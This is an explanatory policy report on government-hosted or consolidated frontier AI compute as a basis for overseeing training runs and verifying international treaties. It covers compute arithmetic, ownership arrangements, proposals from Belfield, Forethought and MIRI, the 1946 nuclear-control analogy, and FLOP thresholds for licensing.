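# State-hosted frontier compute as a basis for overseeing AI training and verifying treaties

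## What state-hosted frontier compute is and what it is meant to make possible

State-hosted frontier compute is a collection of AI chips large enough to train the most capable models of its time, housed in a facility that a government owns, secures or supervises on site. The chips and the model may belong to a company. A national laboratory that lends its own machine to a developer counts as a host, and so does a government that stations guards and technical staff inside a data center full of Amazon's servers. Chip consolidation is a looser arrangement in which AI chips are moved into a limited number of declared and monitored facilities, and the state need not own any of them.

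To control the largest training runs, a regulator has to know in advance that a run is coming, check that the chips are doing what the developer declared, review the records afterwards and stop the work if something goes wrong. Two states that agree by treaty to limit such runs need to do the same to each other, with much less goodwill. Inspectors could attempt all of this at a private data center, but hosting the compute would give the regulator a permanent presence in the building and control of the doors and the power supply. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, mentions an international version in which the parties to an agreement would build and guard "neutral data centers" together.

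### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers (its parameters, or weights) and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training means finding good values for those numbers.

The search begins with pretraining. The developer feeds in trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), the network predicts each next token, and after every batch an algorithm adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the predictions. This takes weeks or months. One chip could neither hold the model nor finish the job in a human lifetime, so the developer splits the work across tens of thousands of chips, which must exchange their corrections before the next batch can begin. Pretraining therefore needs extremely fast links between chips, as well as chips that multiply large tables of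 numbers very quickly, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) or similar designs. One example of such equipment is Lux, a US government AI machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that opened to scientists in late 2026. According to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026), each of its 4,000-odd chips has 288 gigabytes of fast memory and its own 400-gigabit network connection. With slower links, the chips would spend much of their time waiting. Developers have therefore preferred to pretrain on one campus, although methods that need less communication are making this less necessary.

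In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model makes many attempts at tasks with a checkable result, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing broken software. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing the attempts usually takes most of the computing. Separate groups of chips can do this in parallel, sending out finished attempts and receiving updated weights, so this stage can use slower links between groups than pretraining can.

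Inference is running the model to answer requests. Each copy needs only enough chips to hold its weights, which can take anywhere from a single server to a few racks, and the copies don't need to communicate with each other. The same chips can serve all three purposes, and an operator can switch between them by loading different software. This makes monitoring harder, because a hall of chips generating text could be serving customers or producing attempts for reinforcement learning.

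Final training runs can also account for only a minority of a laboratory's computing. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. Research and development took a larger share in 2024, but most of that went to research and experiments rather than final runs. A host that took in only the final runs would have housed a minority of OpenAI's chips.

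### Counting compute

The size of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A cluster's speed is FLOP per second. For a run on identical chips, the total follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilization × seconds of running time

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, after time lost waiting for data, for each other and for repairs. Large training runs commonly reach about 30 to 50 percent.

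*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) lists Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, at 200,000 chips with a combined peak of 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A ninety-day training run (about 7.8 million seconds) on the whole cluster at 40 percent utilization would use roughly 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An inspector who knew the chips and the dates but not the utilization could assume 100 percent and get an upper bound of about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

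The model's size and training data give a second estimate of total compute. Pretraining a standard network takes about six operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters that are active for that token. Pretraining a model with a trillion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the Colossus run. If a developer's account of the model and its account of the hardware give very different totals, one of them is wrong or incomplete.

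Clusters contain different chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory and networking, so a million chips in one well-connected data center count the same as a million of those chips spread across a thousand sites.

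A computer's peak speed also depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Lux peaks at 40 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second) with 4-bit numbers, 20 with 8-bit numbers and about 0.3 with the 64-bit numbers of traditional scientific computing. Comparing FLOP figures without knowing their precision can therefore lead to errors of a factor of a hundred.

A site with fewer chips can do the same training run, but it takes longer. Lux, at its 8-bit peak, is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. At equal precision and utilization, it would need almost five years for a run that Colossus could do in ninety days. The largest private site today could do that run in about twelve days.

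### Why regulators look to compute

Ideally, a regulator would examine the model itself to see whether it is dangerous, but the UN board's scientists judge that techniques for understanding the inner workings of frontier systems are not yet good enough to verify those systems to an outside party. Chips, unlike data and algorithms, can't easily be copied or sent over a network, and the board gives five reasons for starting with chips.

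Compute is necessary for frontier training, and the amount required has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is detectable because machines on this scale fill large buildings and draw a great deal of power. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025, as much as 250,000 households. Compute is excludable because a government can withhold chips from a buyer, whereas nobody can withhold an algorithm that is already public. It can be quantified with the arithmetic above. It is also concentrated, since few companies own enough of it and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

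These properties make compute useful for oversight, but FLOP measure effort and only indirectly measure danger. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also points out that a developer can get around controls based on hardware location by renting capacity in another jurisdiction.

### Where frontier training happens now

Almost all frontier AI training now happens on machines that companies own. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was a government machine, Summit at Oak Ridge, with 27,648 Nvidia chips. Pilz and colleagues assembled a dataset of about 500 systems and found that the private share of total performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the public share fell below 20 percent. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity and relies on public information, so it would miss a secret government cluster, but Pilz and colleagues think its distribution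 is broadly representative. Epoch AI estimates that total private capacity grows by a factor of 2.7 a year and public capacity by a factor of 1.8. If both rates have held since early 2025, the public share is now closer to 10 percent.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. The company that plans a training run is therefore often not the one that operates the data center, and a regulator may need to deal with both. Even the projects that Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI", which have backing from governments outside the United States, appear to belong mostly to companies.

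Compute is just as concentrated geographically. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that about three-quarters of advanced computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and Pilz and colleagues put China second at 15 percent. Chinese sites can be large, but they are still far smaller than the largest American site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the company-owned Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents.

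The record belongs to Colossus 2, also in Memphis and now owned by SpaceXAI. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) listed 946 megawatts of power for the site's computing equipment. The latest figures in Epoch AI's directory are 1,246 megawatts and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Three companies, including Anthropic, use the site, so its full capacity is an upper limit on any single run there, and actual runs are probably smaller.

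El Capitan, at the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is a better example of state-hosted AI compute than LineShine, at China's national center in Shenzhen. LineShine is first and El Capitan second on the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic. But LineShine runs entirely on conventional processors, and Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) explains that it gains much less speed from lower precision than machines with AI accelerators do. El Capitan's main work is checking the safety and reliability of the American nuclear stockpile, and Capacity Media's *El Capitan topples Frontier as a new exascale supercomputer leads the Top500* reports that it also trains AI models, some of them classified. El Capitan draws 29.69 megawatts.

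Colossus 2 is therefore about forty times as large as El Capitan by power. This figure is rough because El Capitan's number is a benchmark result, while Colossus 2's is an estimate of capacity. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The TOP500 also depends on owners volunteering their results. These uncertainties would not close a fortyfold gap unless some government has a very large machine that is not publicly known.

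Governments are also building, but on a smaller scale. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes Solstice, a planned machine at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If these chips match the Blackwells already in Memphis, Solstice would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth of Colossus 2's current capacity. In July 2026 Argonne was asking industry for ideas on a 100,000-GPU national center and expected private partners to put up at least $6 billion for the first phase, according to Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*.

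The computing capacity a state would need is also growing. Epoch AI finds that the record for capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it projected that, on the trend at the time, the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. No single site has that many today, so a state that wanted to host such a run would have to build a larger data center, take over supervision of private ones, or let the run be split across several sites.

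### The case for hosting

Why would anyone want a government to attempt this? Written out, the argument has five premises.

1. Training a dangerous model takes a very large number of AI chips.
2. A state, or several states together, can gather those chips in a few places.
3. A host can see what the chips in its facilities are doing.
4. A host can stop them.
5. Little computing that matters remains outside.

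If all five hold, whoever controls the hosted facilities can oversee all frontier training, and a state that opens those facilities to foreign inspectors can show that it is keeping a treaty.

Inspecting private data centers would also work only if dangerous training took many chips and little of it escaped the inspectors. Compared with inspection, hosting is meant to make training easier to see and stop, but someone must first bring the chips under a state's guard or supervision. The host's ability to see and stop training may also be only partial. It may know how many chips are running and how much power they draw without knowing what they compute. It may be able to switch off a hall in seconds and still have no way to show a foreign government that the same model is not training somewhere else.

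## Choosing who owns, guards and operates the facilities

How much a host can see and stop depends on who controls entry to the building, who keeps the records of what the chips did, and who can cut the electricity.

Owning shares in an AI company provides none of these. A government could own half of a company without having anyone in its machine halls, and it could guard every hall without owning any shares. On June 10, 2026, President Trump announced that his administration was exploring equity stakes in the major AI companies. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table* compares this idea with an earlier proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", had already called the Sanders proposal a "stupidity tax" and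 warned against nationalization.

### Five arrangements

The options below are ordered from least to most state involvement. The table shows the most likely division of control under each, though a license, lease or treaty could change any entry.

| Arrangement | Keys | Logs | Power switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private site, inspected in place | Company; inspectors visit | Company produces them and the regulator gets copies | Company, on the regulator's order |
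| Private chips on government land | State at the gate, company in the machine hall | Company records the computing; state records entry and electricity use | Company, and the state if it controls the site's supply |
| State-owned site run by a contractor | Contractor, under the state's security rules | Contractor keeps them for the state | Contractor, on the state's instructions |
| One national project | State | State | State |
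| One international project | Host country's guards, under joint rules | Shared among members | Several governments |

The smallest change would be to leave facilities in private hands and inspect them on site. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft along these lines, would have each state report the amount and location of its large concentrations of advanced hardware and negotiate a procedure for admitting independent evaluators. The weakness of this approach is that the company under inspection produces the logs that inspectors rely on. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that mechanisms on the chips could generate the logs automatically, backed by scheduled reviews, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works from the operating records of nuclear plants. This helps only if the company can't tamper with the chips. The company's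 own staff would also have to carry out any shutdown a regulator ordered.

Putting private chips on government land lets the state stop the work without the company's cooperation. The 100,000-GPU center that Argonne has discussed with industry might work this way, since private partners would put up much of the money. The state could guard the perimeter and run the substation without touching a server. It would know who came in and how much electricity the chips drew, but it would still need the company's logs to learn what they were computing. Companies might accept this in return for help with building. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists land, permits, energy and better security as the main things the US government could bring to a partnership.

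At most American national laboratories, the Department of Energy owns the buildings and machines, and a contractor, either a company or a university group, operates them. The government can demand any record and can replace the contractor, but the contractor employs the people who understand the machine from day to day. A contractor that earns a fee for running the site has little reason to hide a training run, but an AI company running the site to train its own model would have the same reasons to hide things as it would in its own facilities.

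In a national project, the government controls the development of the model as well as the building. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the United States will not leave superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) to a startup. The government might not have to ban other projects. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct materials and services toward national defense. A president who used the act to claim most of the necessary chips could make large private training runs impossible in practice. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the act allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

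An international project divides control of the facilities among governments, and its value for oversight depends heavily on whether anyone else may still train frontier models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" to reduce their dependence on the United States and China, with the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The partnership may benefit its members, but unless it had a monopoly on frontier training, inspectors would have one more frontier developer to watch.

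### What a single project could do for oversight

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed specialists in AI safety and governance about how the US government could reduce the dangers of a centralized project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work). She takes no position on whether the government should centralize this work.

Technical teams in her design would report to the leadership at regular intervals, after every set increase in compute, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. The same reports would go to internal auditors and to a risk-monitoring team separate from the people managing the risks. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model or to give an existing one more freedom to act. Staff who disagreed with a decision could use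 a dissent channel that has to resolve the complaint, and a representative would speak for them to keep them anonymous.

Government has had much weaker tools for overseeing private developers. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share their safety tests, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the order didn't require any particular test. Trump revoked it in January 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would have first-hand information and could block a training run before it began. Congress could in principle give a regulator the same power over private data centers, so only part of the advantage comes from centralization.

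Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security services would handle physical, cyber and personnel security. Allies would contribute money, chips, energy and researchers. They could raise objections or withdraw, but the US government would probably make the final decisions. Belfield compares this with the F-35 fighter program, which had one lead contractor and gave allied governments different levels of access. That program became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

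The partnership would begin with a pilot run and expand if that went well. Private and national projects would then join without a ban on outside training, because chip makers would temporarily give the partnership preferred, and perhaps eventually exclusive, access to their newest chips. Older chips would go to licensed companies and agencies once the next generation arrived.

Belfield expects that secrets would be harder to keep in such a project. Allies would have to know when a training run would start, how long it would last, and how much compute and what data it would use. The partnership could share some of this information with rivals, along with redacted safety tests, and it might become the main site for monitoring under an arms control agreement. He prefers a geographically concentrated cluster partly because spreading it over several countries would make it harder to show that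 no secret run was under way.

He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding races, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate. His "private" column leaves out an important alternative, which is companies under the strict inspection regime he recommends elsewhere in the paper. That regime would presumably improve the private scores for safety and security.

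The most detailed international design is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, bases the design on Intelsat, the consortium that governments founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI and would ban all other frontier training on their territory. Countries outside the project that also agreed to stop frontier training would receive equity, restricted access to the project's models and the right to trade in AI products. Countries that refused would lose that trade.

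The monopoly is meant to leave the project without close competitors, so that it could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment. To get far enough ahead, it would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt, which would bring AGI sooner. Forethought accepts AGI's earlier arrival in exchange for more control over stopping and starting.

The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of at least six founders. Forethought's examples of major decisions are the values that developers train into the models, the release of weights, and deployment. If starting a training run counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could start one even if everyone else objected.

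The other founders would then rely on physical protection. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and at least six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. But a government whose soldiers surround a building can probably disconnect a kill switch. Splitting the weights protects a stored copy much better than a working system, because the weights must be in usable form while a model trains or runs. Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and says its specifics are almost certainly off.

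An earlier note, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), guessed that centralizing Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good, but stressed how uncertain this was. A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, though regulation could also reduce it somewhat. A single project might also prompt China to centralize and speed up. Its model weights would be harder to steal but a more attractive target. The largest worry was concentration of power. A government could promise to let companies sell access to its models, or to limit what the project may do, and then change its mind. When several developers compete, each has to offer good access to survive, whatever the government has promised.

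The two notes contradict each other less than they seem to. The 2024 note is mostly about a project close to the US government, and what would make such a project obey its own rules once it had enormous power. The kill switches and divided weights in the 2026 note are an attempt to solve that problem by putting some of the restraints in equipment that other governments hold. Concentration of power is still among the main concerns the 2026 note lists.

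### Consolidating chips without nationalizing them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that relies on chip consolidation. According to its commentary on the website If Anyone Builds It, consolidation would cover nearly all AI chips, including every cluster above a small size. A large data center could stay where it is and in private hands, as long as its own government and a new international agency could monitor it. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

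The drafters chose physical consolidation because current chips lack the security features inspectors would need to trust remote reports. They see no other feasible option short of destroying the world's chips. Citing earlier estimates, they think robust on-chip monitoring is two to five years away, and they hope technicians could retrofit existing chips in one or two years. Consolidation might then become unnecessary.

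MIRI's draft can leave data centers privately owned partly because it bans the largest training runs. The large sites would do work such as running old models, and their owners would never possess a new frontier model. Belfield and Forethought want someone trustworthy to continue frontier training, so they have to decide who that should be and who will control the result. If a treaty allowed frontier runs, private ownership would be a harder question, since a company could gain a great deal by slightly exceeding its permit.

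Most proposed agreements do not include consolidation. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) classified the measures in eight of them and found consolidation in only one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the paper version of MIRI's agreement. The other seven generally leave the chips where they are and rely on monitoring. Six include a registry of chip locations, and six provide for on-site inspections. Five allow challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites, and four provide for tamper-proof cameras.

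Several proposals also build controls into the computing itself. Four use cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, and four restrict the speed of communication between chips. Three include kill switches, and three require an authority's approval before training. Aguirre's proposal is the only one without on-site inspectors. It combines kill switches, cryptographic proof, licenses for developers and prior approval, so it relies heavily on hardware features that developers can't bypass.

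These counts don't show that seven groups considered and rejected consolidation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), one of the seven, assumes that states will be involved in future major AI projects, which would make some form of hosting likely anyway.

Koopmanschap and Barten favor consolidation as a foundation for the other measures. If inspectors still had doubts after using the cameras, measurements and reruns, an operator could cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. Operators can already do this at a large private campus, so consolidation would help mainly by bringing in chips that are now scattered. Their analysis excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, where the choice of owner would matter most.

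### The argument of 1946

The strongest reason for giving dangerous work to a public authority comes from the first months of the nuclear age. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State formed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had chaired a large public power company. Consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer prepared the proposal, and the committee completed it in March.

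*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concludes that no system of inspection could give reasonable security if nations promised not to build atomic bombs but could still mine uranium and run reactors. The report argues that finding a mine would not reveal a violation, because the mine would be legal. Inspectors would have to work out what the owner meant to do with the ore. Meanwhile, every nation would worry that its rivals were cheating and be tempted to cheat as well.

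The committee proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run the dangerous plants. Anyone else who opened a uranium or thorium mine would break the rules by the "mere fact" of having one, whatever its purpose, so the mine itself would be a warning sign, or "red light".

This makes an inspector's job much easier. Suppose there are 200 lawful data centers, one of which is secretly training a forbidden model, and the inspectors' test catches 90 percent of offenders and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest operators. On average, the inspectors would flag about ten honest sites, so a flagged site would have only about a one in twelve chance of being guilty. If only the authority may run such data centers, any other one the inspectors find is a violation, whatever its chips were computing.

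The committee had two further reasons for making the authority an operator. The authority could design its plants for easy auditing from the start, and might even leave a uranium deposit unmined if mining there would be too hard to audit. Running the plants would also keep the inspectors competent. A body that only policed other people's work would soon fail to recognize new dangers, and good scientists wouldn't want to join it.

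The authority would have let nations operate research reactors and some power reactors under license, leasing them fuel in a "denatured" form that the committee considered unsuitable for bombs. In its letter in *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946, official copy), the committee welcomed the freedom this gave national and private research. But *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes drawing the line between safe and dangerous work as one of the hardest problems.

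For AI, an ordinary data center can fall on either side of that line. The chips that serve customers can also train models, so the existence of a private data center proves a violation only if private companies are barred from running large AI services at all. A public authority would then have to take over most of the cloud industry. If the monopoly covers only frontier training, as in Forethought's plan, private companies can lawfully keep clusters large enough for frontier training, and inspectors still have to determine what the chips are used for.

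Two measures could restore part of the warning signal. If the partnership in Belfield's plan had exclusive rights to the newest chips, a large cluster of them anywhere else would be suspicious in itself, though a bigger cluster of older chips could still do the same training run. Chips with deliberately slow links between them might be an equivalent of denatured nuclear fuel, since they could run models for customers but would be poor at pretraining. They will offer less protection as developers learn to train with less communication between chips.

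MIRI's draft is closest to the 1946 rule because it would treat any cluster outside the monitored facilities as a violation, regardless of who owned it or what it was used for. This suggests that such a rule requires a complete list of permitted sites but not state ownership of them. Inspectors would still have to check the work at the listed sites.

Ownership would help more with design and expertise. A public builder could put training and customer services in separate halls and meter the connections between them. A regulator could require the same of new private sites through a license, but rebuilding existing ones would be expensive. The committee's warning about expertise seems even more relevant to AI, where methods change every few months. An agency that has never trained a large model would depend on the companies to tell it what to look for. It is much less clear whether the agency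 would have to train frontier models itself or could learn enough from smaller ones and from hiring experienced staff.

A bigger problem with using the 1946 argument to support a national project is that the committee thought dangerous work became safer when an organization acting for all nations took it away from competing ones. A project run by one government leaves the competition in place and may make it fiercer. Even Forethought's international version excludes China from the founding members and gives one country most of the votes.

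The committee also wanted to spread the authority's plants around the world, so that a government that seized one would gain no great advantage and would warn everyone else of its intentions. Seizing a data center would be an equally clear warning, but it might come too late, because the model could already be on the machines. A thief could also copy the weights without seizing the data center.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines this history for lessons about AI and identifies several other differences. Governments funded and controlled early nuclear technology, whereas companies lead in AI and would probably continue to lead whatever governments did. AI is also already economically important and used around the world, and controlling its supply chain would disrupt industry more. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework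 for AI Governance* rejects the comparison as a basis for policy because AI is so general-purpose.

The Soviet Union never accepted the plan. Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations in June 1946, the Soviets responded with their own proposal, and the talks had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks had more than enough reasons to fail, including growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the authority could have worked if governments had agreed to it.

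It does show how difficult such agreement is. Governments eventually accepted IAEA inspection of nationally owned plants, which the committee had thought inadequate by itself. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* says that states adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. The same could easily happen with AI, and inspectors would then have to settle for private sites.

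### When the host judges its own training

The 1946 committee wanted the same organization to develop atomic energy and to control it. In a state that trains its own models, the officials who decide whether a run is safe would work for the organization that paid for the run, promised results and fears losing to a rival. A company has similar incentives, but an independent regulator can at least oversee it.

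Regulators can come to serve an industry's interests even when they don't own it. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (Adam Thierer, R Street Institute, 2026) cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that a commission responsible for an industry's performance is under constant pressure to protect the companies it relies on. Kahn later led the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline fares and routes, and concluded that the board was so captured that Congress should abolish it.

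The government's investment would add to the pressure. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) suspect AI companies would accept government shareholders because the companies expect favorable policies worth more than the shares. A government with hundreds of billions of dollars invested in a training cluster would have an even more direct reason to keep it running.

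The conflict of interest is weaker when the state only owns or guards the facility. It can then stop a company's training run without admitting a failure of its own, though it may be reluctant to do so if it badly wants the model for defense. The conflict is strongest in a national project, where the people who train the model, own the facility and judge the run all answer to the same leadership.

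Outside auditors are one possible remedy. Belfield suggests that an international agency modeled on the IAEA could oversee the partnership he proposes and the licensed bodies that receive its models. But those auditors would need to understand frontier training, and Forethought warned in a 2024 note that a single project would leave fewer people outside it with the skills and motive to expose wrongdoing. A government could partly offset this by funding independent research groups and letting staff move between them and the project. Hastings-Woodhouse relies more on internal auditors and the separate risk-monitoring team she proposes. They would have better access, but their careers would depend on the project.

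Belfield also calls for oversight by Congress and the courts. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent because, he writes, its money went into an account hidden from Congress, the cabinet and even the vice president. He expects an allied project to be more open because partners and investors would insist on clear terms before paying. A classified national project would face less of that pressure, so Congress would have to write its rights of access into law at the start, while it could still withhold the budget.

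A government can also separate the host from the regulator. The United States did this for nuclear power in 1974. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and licensed reactors, and gave the licensing to a new agency. For AI, one department could operate the data centers and another could approve or reject training runs. The separation would be stronger if the regulator's own staff received the logs directly and had the authority to cut the power without asking the project's director. Both agencies would still answer to the same president, so this protects against a careless project much better than against a president determined to misuse one. It also wouldn't reassure a rival state, which would want to see evidence for itself.

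### Thierer's case against government control

Thierer objects to outright nationalization and to "soft" versions such as equity stakes. He argues that markets discover useful ideas by letting many companies try things and fail, whereas officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. In his view, companies would put their effort into pleasing politicians, and the United States would lose the private investment and competition that gave it its technological lead. A government with influence over AI models could also use that influence to control what people read and say. He would deal with the risks through broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulations.

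His examples of political interference are the most relevant to hosting. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. An official who controlled a data center's power could put similar pressure on an AI company for reasons unrelated to safety. The historical evidence on innovation is harder to apply because it comes mostly from communications, media and airlines, where nobody expected a new product to cause a catastrophe. Slower progress is also part of the purpose for anyone who wants time to pause at a dangerous point. Forethought still shares some of the worry about innovation, and Belfield concedes that his plan might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one.

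Much of the argument is about ownership, so it is strongest against a national project and weakest against inspecting private sites. Thierer would probably dislike strict inspection too, because he also argues that licensing and extensive reviews protect established companies. A regulator that covered only the few largest training runs would spare most of the startups he wants to protect, but it would still burden any newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

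Governments can also interfere without owning or hosting anything. The Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* recounts that in June 2026 the Trump administration abruptly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the company suspended access to both for all users. Cato wants Congress to reject federal ownership stakes and clarify the limits of agencies' existing powers. A law on hosting would need similar limits, including a list of the grounds for cutting a facility's power and a court that can quickly order it restored.

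## Declaring and licensing a training run

A law that limits when officials may cut the power would also have to specify which training runs need permission and how developers get it. The steps would range from setting a threshold and counting the chips to deciding what happens to the finished model. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, covers most of them in enough detail to test. It would ban frontier training and license only much smaller runs, but a regime that allowed frontier runs would need much the same paperwork.

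### Setting the threshold

MIRI's drafters use FLOP as a stand-in for danger because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Koopmanschap and Barten classified eight proposals, four of which name a threshold: MIRI's, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). They also collected the figures in this table.

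| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Computing speed banned above | Computing speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for further training of existing models | 10²² FLOP (monitored) | No figure | 16 H100-equivalents, about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second (monitored) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
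| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licensed) | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (licensed) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licensed) | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (licensed) |

The ninety-day run on Colossus from the first section, at about 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would fit under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP but would be about 600 times MIRI's limit. Colossus also exceeded both proposed speed limits in early 2025, when it peaked at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, twice Aguirre's limit and twenty times Miotti's. At 40 percent utilization, a machine running at Miotti's speed limit would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so training runs would rarely reach the limit on total FLOP. A machine at Aguirre's limit would need about 290 days.

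MIRI's ban starts slightly below the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because developers get better results from the same compute each year. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these models have public weights, so a treaty could not stop people from using them. The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to keep anyone from improving them much. The head of the treaty's technical body could change any of these limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, agreed to keep it.

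A threshold also needs a rule for counting operations. An 8-bit operation does less work than a 16-bit one, so a developer might want to count it as half an operation. MIRI's draft prevents this by using either the 16-bit equivalent or the number of operations in the format the developer used, whichever is higher.

Hosting gives the regulator a ceiling on the size of a training run, although it doesn't help anyone decide at what size a run becomes dangerous. If a developer reserves 2,000 H100s in a state facility for sixty days, the host knows from the reservation alone that the run can't exceed about 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice that in 8-bit. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit, the run would use about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. With a licensing threshold of 10²⁵, the run could fall on either side depending on precision and utilization, so the host would have to get both from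 the developer or measure them.

### Listing the chips

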